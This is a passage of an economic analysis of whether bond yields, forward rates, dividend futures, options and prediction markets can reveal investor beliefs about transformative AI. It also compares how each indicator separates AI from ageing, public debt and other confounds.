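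Total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing investment has fallen while spending on data centres has grown. Horwich takes this as a sign that AI investment is not yet having much effect on the whole economy. AI investment may also have contributed to the fall in housing investment by raising interest rates. If the supply of savings is roughly fixed, data centres can get a larger share only if higher rates discourage other borrowers, and home buyers and builders are especially sensitive to rates. The Federal Reserve's fight against inflation has also kept rates high, so the fall in housing investment doesn't show how much of the pressure on rates came from AI.

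Households show little sign of planning for an AI boom. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, doubts that many people expect a richer economy to make them richer. They don't seem to be saving out of fear either, since the US personal saving rate is near its historical low. But investors' optimism may raise share prices and so lead people with no view about AI to spend more. The S&P 500 rose by 80% between ChatGPT's launch and late July 2026, and McKay estimates that Americans spend about three cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. In Horwich's article, he puts the extra spending at between 0.5% and 1% of GDP each year. That would push real rates up in much the same way as the Ramsey rule describes, although the people spending more may be responding only to the growth in their portfolios.

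### October's AI scare

If AI investment is holding yields up, doubts about its financing should bring them down. That seems to have happened in mid-October 2026. On 15 October the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points to 5.10% and the thirty-year yield fell by 10 basis points to 5.43%, after yields had already fallen from their highs the day before. They fell even though two inflation reports had come in above expectations, which would normally raise yields.

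*AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributes the fall in yields to worries that the AI boom may not last. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar that week. The research firm Gartner estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, but would get only $3.6 trillion. Yardeni argues that investors expected less growth because lenders were becoming more reluctant and investment would slow.

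This need not conflict with the release studies, in which good AI news lowers yields, because the two involve different kinds of news. A new model changes beliefs about what AI can do, whereas the price of CoreWeave's bonds depends on whether CoreWeave, a heavily indebted customer of the chipmakers, can repay its lenders. A powerful new model could make AI's long-run effects more likely while also reducing the value of an old data centre.

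Investors may also have moved money from risky company bonds into Treasuries. This would lower Treasury yields even if nobody had changed their growth forecast, and it would be consistent with the simultaneous fall in AI companies' bonds. A decline of 9 basis points is not much larger than an ordinary day's movement, so this episode is weak evidence at best.

### The dispute at the Federal Reserve

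Michael Barr expects AI to raise r*, while Kevin Warsh expects it to hold down inflation and allow lower real rates. Stephen Miran made an argument similar to Warsh's in November 2025, while he was a Federal Reserve governor. Christensen and Rudebusch interpret Warsh and Miran's view as implying a lower r*.

The disagreement depends partly on timing. If AI lets the economy produce 3% more next year but spending rises by only 1%, firms have spare capacity and the Federal Reserve can cut rates. If spending instead rises by 4%, because companies are building data centres and shareholders feel rich, the Fed has to raise them. McKay thinks the second case describes 2026 better, because AI has so far added more to demand than to what the economy can produce. According to Horwich, software prices fell for many years but have been flat or rising since generative AI arrived, partly because computer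 hardware has become more expensive. None of three measures of US productivity shows a boom.

Warsh could still be right once the productivity gains arrive, but spare capacity would lower r* only temporarily unless demand kept lagging behind supply for many years. Over the longer horizon that matters for r*, Barr's argument seems stronger. Reuters reports that the Institute of International Finance, a banking industry group, also expects a successful AI boom to raise r*, because companies will want to invest more relative to what people save.

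Miran's explanation of interest rates has changed. In September 2025 he argued that slower population growth and President Trump's trade and tax policies had lowered the neutral real rate, perhaps to around zero, as Yung reports in *Miran Argues Fed Rates Too Restrictive By 200 BPS*. He concluded that the Federal Reserve's policy rate was about two percentage points too high. A year later, in the article that Econbrowser discusses, he attributed high real rates to rapid future growth.

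He could hold both views if he thinks the neutral rate is low now but will rise as growth picks up. But if long-term real yields are high because of expected future growth, the neutral rate would be high five to ten years from now, which is much closer to Barr's position than to the one Miran took in November 2025.

The effect of growth on r* also depends on where the growth comes from. Cristina Arellano, also of the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that the technology sector produces about 15% of US output but only 7% of what Americans consume. Since the Ramsey rule depends on consumption growth, a boom made up largely of data-centre construction could raise GDP growth a good deal but affect r* less than Miran's argument suggests.

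## Which indicators survive the confounds

Yields can rise because investors expect growth, because governments borrow more or because companies are building data centres. An indicator of beliefs about transformative AI has to rule out at least some of these other causes, and it has to move noticeably. To compare indicators, suppose investors who had ignored transformative AI come to see a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% five years from now. As in the earlier examples, utility is logarithmic and ρ is 1%.

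| Indicator | What it removes | What it leaves | Effect of the new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year real yield | Inflation | Ageing, public debt, term and liquidity premiums | +0.78 points |
| Hump in real forward rates | Ageing and other slow trends | Premiums that differ by maturity | +1.4 points |
| Ten-year real yield around 30 AI releases | Slow trends | Other news | +0.026 points per release |
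| Gap between two countries' real yields | Ageing, if their populations are similar | Exchange-rate expectations | Almost none |
| Treasury price relative to TIPS of the same date | Real interest rates, extinction risk | Inflation, liquidity | None |
| Futures price of dividends in year 10 | Interest rates, extinction risk | Payout policy, hedging | +8% |
| $1 contract on very high US growth in 2034 | Ageing, public debt | Fees, the low value of money in a boom | +3 cents |

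No published study seems to compare the indicators in this way. The last column comes from applying the pricing rule V = E[M × Y] to each indicator, so the sizes it shows are illustrative, not estimates of what investors believe.

### The level of yields and the shape of the forward curve

A rise of 0.78 percentage points in the ten-year yield would be hard to recognise, because Rachel's range for r* alone is 1.2 points wide. A 50% chance of the same boom would add 4.7 points, more than the largest estimate of how far ageing has lowered rates. Chow and colleagues argued that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years, which is the kind of claim that the level of yields tests best. The level of yields is much weaker evidence about whether markets expect a moderate chance of transformative AI, or a distant one.

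Survey-based estimates of interest rates avoid the term and liquidity premiums in bond prices. Christensen and Rudebusch describe an estimate of r* from the Blue Chip survey, in which professional forecasters project the Federal Reserve's policy rate and inflation for a five-year period starting about five years ahead. Subtracting projected inflation from the projected policy rate gives a real rate. This rate rose by about one percentage point between 2020 and 2025, much as the estimates from bond prices did, so premiums probably don't explain the whole rise in the bond-based estimates. But ageing, debt and growth still affect the survey measure, and forecasters may simply adjust their projections when bond yields move.

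The forward curve can separate some of these forces by their timing. Ageing changes rates gradually, so it tilts the curve without bending it much, while an expected arrival date for transformative AI adds a hump. A simple measure of the hump is the forward rate for years 5 to 10 minus the average of the rates for years 0 to 5 and years 10 to 15, which cancels any straight-line trend. The table gives illustrative changes in each rate, in percentage points.

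| Cause | Years 0–5 | Years 5–10 | Years 10–15 | Hump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a boom starting in year 5 | 0 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| The same 10%, spread evenly over 15 years | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Ageing that lowers rates by 8 basis points a year | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Data-centre borrowing that raises rates for five years | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

The second row is the main weakness, because investors who spread their probabilities as widely as most forecasters do would leave almost no hump.

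The hump is also sensitive to measurement error. In terms of yields, it equals 3 × (ten-year yield) − 1.5 × (five-year yield + fifteen-year yield), so an error of 5 basis points in the ten-year yield becomes 15 in the hump, though that would still be small next to 1.4 points. Term premiums are a bigger problem, because they don't rise in a straight line with maturity, and they change when the Treasury sells more bonds of one maturity or pension funds want more of another. Changes in the hump are therefore safer to follow than its level.

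In the closest published work, Andrews and Farboodi compared forward rates to look for growing uncertainty, not an arrival date. Yields on 2 December 2026 imply an average real rate of 2.9% over the next ten years and about 3.5% over the following twenty, but forward rates could rise and then fall within either period, and that would not be visible in the average.

### What thirty releases can detect

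Watching yields around AI news removes ageing almost completely. What remains is ordinary noise, and there is a lot of it.

If a yield typically moves by 6 basis points a day, and each day's movement is independent of the last, its change over 30 days has a standard deviation of 6 × √30, or about 33 basis points. The average change across 30 separate windows has a standard deviation of 33/√30, or about 6 basis points, so it must exceed about 12 basis points to be significant at the 5% level.

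Real releases come in clusters, so their windows share many days. With 30-day windows around the 30 dates that Andrews and Farboodi use, the standard error of a simple average rises to about 9 basis points, as if there were only 14 separate windows. The threshold for significance rises to about 17 basis points.

The belief in the first table would add 78 basis points to the ten-year yield. If investors adopted this belief in equal steps over 30 releases, each release would add 2.6 basis points, far too little to detect. Even if the windows never overlapped, a researcher would need about 600 windows, or more than seventy years of trading. If investors reacted fully within three days, about 60 releases would be enough. Three-day windows are therefore much better at detecting quick reactions, though they miss reactions that come before or after the window.

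A change in beliefs would have to be large before 30-day windows revealed it. Thirty releases that each added 17 basis points would raise the ten-year yield by about five percentage points in total. By the earlier formula, this corresponds to investors raising their probability of transformative AI within ten years from zero to 40%. So failing to find an effect is weak evidence that beliefs have not changed.

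Significant results also need some caution, because when only large estimates can reach statistical significance, those that do tend to exaggerate the true effect. Björkegren's average fall of 19.5 basis points in ten-year Treasury yields around closed-model releases is close to the smallest that such a design can reliably detect. The true fall may well be smaller, which would also help explain the implausibly large totals in these studies.

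### Comparing countries

Subtracting a second country's yield also reduces the noise. If the two populations are ageing in the same way, it removes the effect of ageing too. The difference could then show which country investors expect to gain more from AI.

Free movement of capital removes most of the signal from differences in real interest rates between countries. Suppose people in one country expect their consumption to grow two percentage points a year faster than people in another country expect theirs to. With log utility and no lending across borders, the first country's real rate would be two points higher. If investors can lend anywhere, they move money towards the higher return until the gap closes. Both countries' rates rise, and the difference between them no longer reflects the difference in expected growth.

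Any remaining gap mostly reflects expected changes in exchange rates. If investors thought the faster-growing country's currency would gain 1% a year in purchasing power, they would accept a real yield there one percentage point lower. The country with the most to gain from AI could then have the lower yield. A worldwide boom or human extinction would affect both countries alike, so it would not show up in the gap.

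Capital doesn't move quite that freely, and Chow and colleagues still find a weak link between a country's expected growth and its real rate. Detecting the link takes about 190 independent observations if expected growth explains 2% of the changes in rates, and about 35 if it explains 10%. Countries whose yields move together don't count as independent. Cross-country data are better suited to testing whether growth affects interest rates than to tracking beliefs about AI. No published study seems to have compared countries' exposure to AI while holding their age structures fixed.

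### Two assets that pay on the same date

Extinction risk cancels out of the price ratio between Treasuries and TIPS that mature on the same date, so Andrews and Farboodi used that ratio to test one explanation for the fall in yields around AI releases.

The ratio is much less useful for detecting beliefs about AI. In a boom, a dollar is worth very little whether or not it is protected against inflation, so Treasuries and TIPS again lose value in the same proportion. The ratio moves mainly with expected inflation, and its movements are puzzling. Andrews and Farboodi find that breakeven inflation fell at all maturities around the releases that disappointed forecasters, and most at short ones. Around the impressive releases, it fell only at long maturities. Perhaps disappointing models make investors expect weaker spending over the next few years, but many other explanations are possible.

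A more informative pair is a dividend and a dollar that arrive on the same date. Dividend futures provide exactly that. The buyer agrees today on a price to pay in, say, year 10, and in return receives whatever dividends the companies in a share index pay that year. Since both payments fall on the same date, the futures price is

futures price = E[M × D]/E[M]

where D is the dividend. Extinction risk cancels out, as it does for the two bonds. The formula is also an average of possible dividends, in which each future's weight depends on how likely it is and how much investors value money there. As long as companies pay higher dividends in a boom, a greater chance of one must raise this average, whatever the value of σ.

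Share prices don't have that property. The table shows how a 10% chance of a boom, as in the first table, would change the price of a dividend due in year 10 if dividends grow as fast as the economy.

| σ | Price if the buyer pays today | Futures price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +10% | +16% |
| 1 | 0% | +8% |
| 0.5 | −8% | +2% |

This use of dividend futures is proposed rather than established, but their prices are public. In 2026, S&P 500 dividend futures implied that dividends would grow modestly in dollars but fall after inflation, according to CME Group's *Why are investors ebullient about equities but dour over dividends*. For the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100, they implied roughly no growth after inflation. Taken at face value, these prices imply that an AI boom is unlikely before the contracts expire.

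Dividend futures prices are probably lower than the dividends investors expect. CME Group, which runs the market, compared prices in the fourth quarter of each year since 2015 with the dividends that S&P 500 companies went on to pay. The dividends were higher in almost every case, with 2020 as the exception. CME Group attributes the gap to banks that sell dividend futures to hedge other products. Buyers also demand a discount for bearing risk. Changes in the futures price should therefore be more informative than its level, although they can mislead too. *On the timing and pricing of dividends*, which recovers the value of near-term dividends from other derivatives, finds that these values fluctuate more than the dividends themselves.

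Economic growth may also fail to raise dividends. CME Group notes that US productivity grew by nearly 3% a year between 1997 and 2012, yet dividends on the S&P 500 did not grow especially fast.

Comparing dividend futures with share prices shows how far ahead investors are looking. CME Group's *The growing divide between equity indices and dividend futures* reports that the S&P 500 has risen by 275% since 2016, while the present value of its next ten years of dividends has risen by only 56%. The share of the index's value that comes from the next decade's dividends has therefore fallen by 58%. This pattern would appear if investors expected AI to raise profits mostly after the mid-2030s. CME Group's simpler explanation is that technology companies now make up more of the index and pay out little of their profit.

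### Share options

A call option gives its owner the right to buy an asset at a fixed price. If that price is far above today's, the option pays only if the asset's value rises enormously. *Tail SP 500 Call Options*, an online post from early 2025, recommends such options to people who expect rapid AI progress. The S&P 500 then stood at about 6,100. An option to buy it at 12,000 at the end of 2028 cost roughly $20 and would pay $2,000 if the index reached 14,000 by then.

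These options are sensitive to small probabilities. An investor with log utility who holds the index values a future dollar at today's index level divided by the future level. That ratio is 0.44 if the index reaches 14,000. An extra 2% chance of reaching it would add 2% × $2,000 × 0.44, or about $17, and nearly double the option's price. By comparison, an extra 2% chance of transformative AI within ten years would add at most 0.2 points to the ten-year real yield.

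A commenter on the post calculated that option prices implied a 1.8% chance of the index passing 12,000 by the end of 2028. The index had doubled in 4.3% of past four-year periods. As the Minneapolis Fed's *Current and historical market based probabilities* explains, probabilities implied by option prices also reflect how much investors value money in each outcome, and investors value it less after a large rise than after a large fall. Adjusting for this with log utility raises the 1.8% to about 3%, close to the historical frequency. In early 2025, option prices showed no sign of an unusual chance of an AI boom before 2029.

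Option prices also have confounds. Another commenter estimated that the right to buy the index at 10,000 at the end of 2029 would rise from about $170 to $370 if traders merely expected yearly price swings of 20% instead of 15%. Inflation or a bubble could also double the index. The gap between buying and selling prices was extremely wide, so the quoted price of a rarely traded option may be wrong by more than the effect someone is looking for.

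More recent evidence comes from Nasdaq 100 options. Moontower's *The singularity trade* reports that in late May 2026, bets on large rises were becoming more expensive and insurance against large falls cheaper. Options also implied unusually large swings in individual companies' shares relative to the index. Moontower connects this with an expectation that a handful of AI companies will take business from the rest. If that is right, investors are expecting a transfer between companies rather than a broad boom, in which most shares would presumably rise together.

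Relationships estimated before the AI boom may not hold now. For individual US shares, high prices for options that insure against a fall used to predict low returns. *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* (2026) finds that this link weakened from one period to the next and vanished at long horizons in 2023–2026. Small investors now trade far more options, and a few large AI companies dominate the market.

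### Contracts on growth and AI milestones

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Their prices contain useful information about short-run questions. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, studied contracts on the exchange Kalshi from 30 days to one hour before official data came out. The prices helped predict months of high inflation even when the average forecast on Kalshi was close to that of economists surveyed by Reuters. But traders can learn from their mistakes on inflation every month, and they have had no AI growth boom to learn from.

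Contracts on long-run growth now include Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2030*, which has a top band of "6.1% or above", and *US real GDP growth in 2034*, which settles on the official estimate due in early 2035. Inferring growth expectations from them requires no assumption about ageing or public debt. However, the top band for 2030 is far too wide to distinguish transformative growth from an ordinary recovery. The US economy grew by more than 7% in 1984 while recovering from a recession, and growth at that rate would fall in the same band as growth of 30%.

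Long-dated contracts are also worth little when they pay in dollars. With nominal interest rates of 5%, a guaranteed dollar in early 2035 is worth about 67 cents today, unless the exchange pays interest in the meantime. If growth had jumped to 30% at the end of 2031, people would be more than twice as rich by 2035 as they would otherwise have been, so the dollar would be worth less than half as much to them. A 10% chance of that boom would add only about 3 cents to the contract's price, and fees could take much of that. A contract that pays out on extinction would be worth nothing to its owner.

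A contract that paid one share of a broad index fund instead of one dollar would fix part of this. For an investor with log utility who holds the index, the share's higher price in a boom would exactly offset the lower value of each dollar to that investor, so the contract's price divided by the share's current price would equal the probability of the event. The result would be only approximate for other investors, and the contract is a suggestion rather than an existing product.

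Contracts on AI itself have the opposite problem, because the event may have little to do with the economy. The price of Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* implies a 44% chance before 2030. The contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, whatever happens to output. If bond investors saw a 44% chance of 30% growth starting at the end of 2029, the ten-year real yield would be almost five percentage points above its level without AI. The actual yield is 2.9%, so the level without AI would have to be about −2%. Either bond investors disagree with the people trading this contract or, more probably, the two groups are pricing different events.

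Even a well-chosen question may attract few forecasters. Metaculus asks when world output will first grow by more than 30% in a year, which almost exactly describes the good case of transformative AI. Andrews and Farboodi counted 144 participants on this question in June 2026 and more than 1,900 on the question about general AI.

### Using several signs at once

Each indicator has its own weaknesses, so it makes sense to look at several together. The next table shows which way each cause should move five of them. The signs are inferences from the models in the earlier sections, not published estimates. "Either" means plausible assumptions lead to opposite signs, and "little" means there is no strong reason to expect a change.

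| Cause | Long real yields | Real term premium | Share prices | Credit spreads | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad growth from AI | Up | Either | Either | Down | Little |
| Concentrated gains from AI | Either | Either | Up | Either | Down |
| Extinction risk | Up | Either | Down | Little | Little |
| AI spending boom without transformative AI | Up | Up | Up at first | Up | Little |
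| Ageing | Down | Either | Either | Little | Either |
| Demand for safe assets | Down | Down | Little | Up | Little |
| Rising markups | Down | Little | Up | Down | Down |
| More public debt | Up | Up | Either | Down | Little |

Credit spreads, the extra yield on company bonds over Treasuries, deserve more use here than they have had so far. The prospect of extinction should leave the spread unchanged, because extinction would cancel both kinds of debt. A corporate spending boom should widen it, because companies would have more debt to repay. Wachter and Wachter say that the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. More government borrowing should narrow the spread by making Treasuries less scarce.

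Some of the firmer signs are also open to challenge. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Raj Chetty (2007) in which good but uncertain news leads firms to postpone investments they can't reverse, which lowers interest rates for a while. Causes can also overlap, because if AI increases demand for safe assets, as PIMCO expects, it could cause a fall in yields that fits the safe-asset row.

The table separates some pairs of causes well:

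- A spending boom and more public debt both raise yields and term premiums, but they move credit spreads in opposite directions.
- Safe-asset demand and rising markups both lower yields. Markups also lower the labour share, and they narrow spreads where safe-asset demand widens them.
- Broad growth and safe-asset demand differ on both yields and spreads.

Ageing and safe-asset demand are harder to separate by direction, but ageing can't lower yields by half a point in a month.

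Expectations of broad growth and of extinction risk don't reliably move any of the indicators in opposite directions. If share prices rise along with yields, extinction risk is unlikely to be the main reason, but if share prices fall while yields rise, either could be. Dividend futures would help distinguish the two, because a greater chance of a boom raises their prices and a greater chance of extinction does not.

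Broad growth and public debt are just as hard to tell apart. Both raise yields and narrow credit spreads, and the term premium helps distinguish them only if one already knows how AI affects it. Dividend futures might separate these too, although government borrowing that stimulates the economy could also raise dividends for a few years.

Concentrated gains from AI closely resemble rising markups, because both raise share prices and lower labour's share of income. A rise in yields would be evidence against markups as the only cause, but a fall would be consistent with either explanation. Farhi and Gourio's accounting offers a better test, because automation lowers labour's share of costs and markups do not.

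The most serious difficulty is that several causes usually operate at once, and two together can have the same effects as a third. Rising markups lift share prices and reduce the labour share, and enough additional public debt raises yields. The combination looks like an AI boom whose gains go to the owners of capital. Investment could help distinguish the two cases, because markups and public debt both tend to reduce private investment, whereas automation increases it. But a spending boom based on mistaken hopes would also increase investment.
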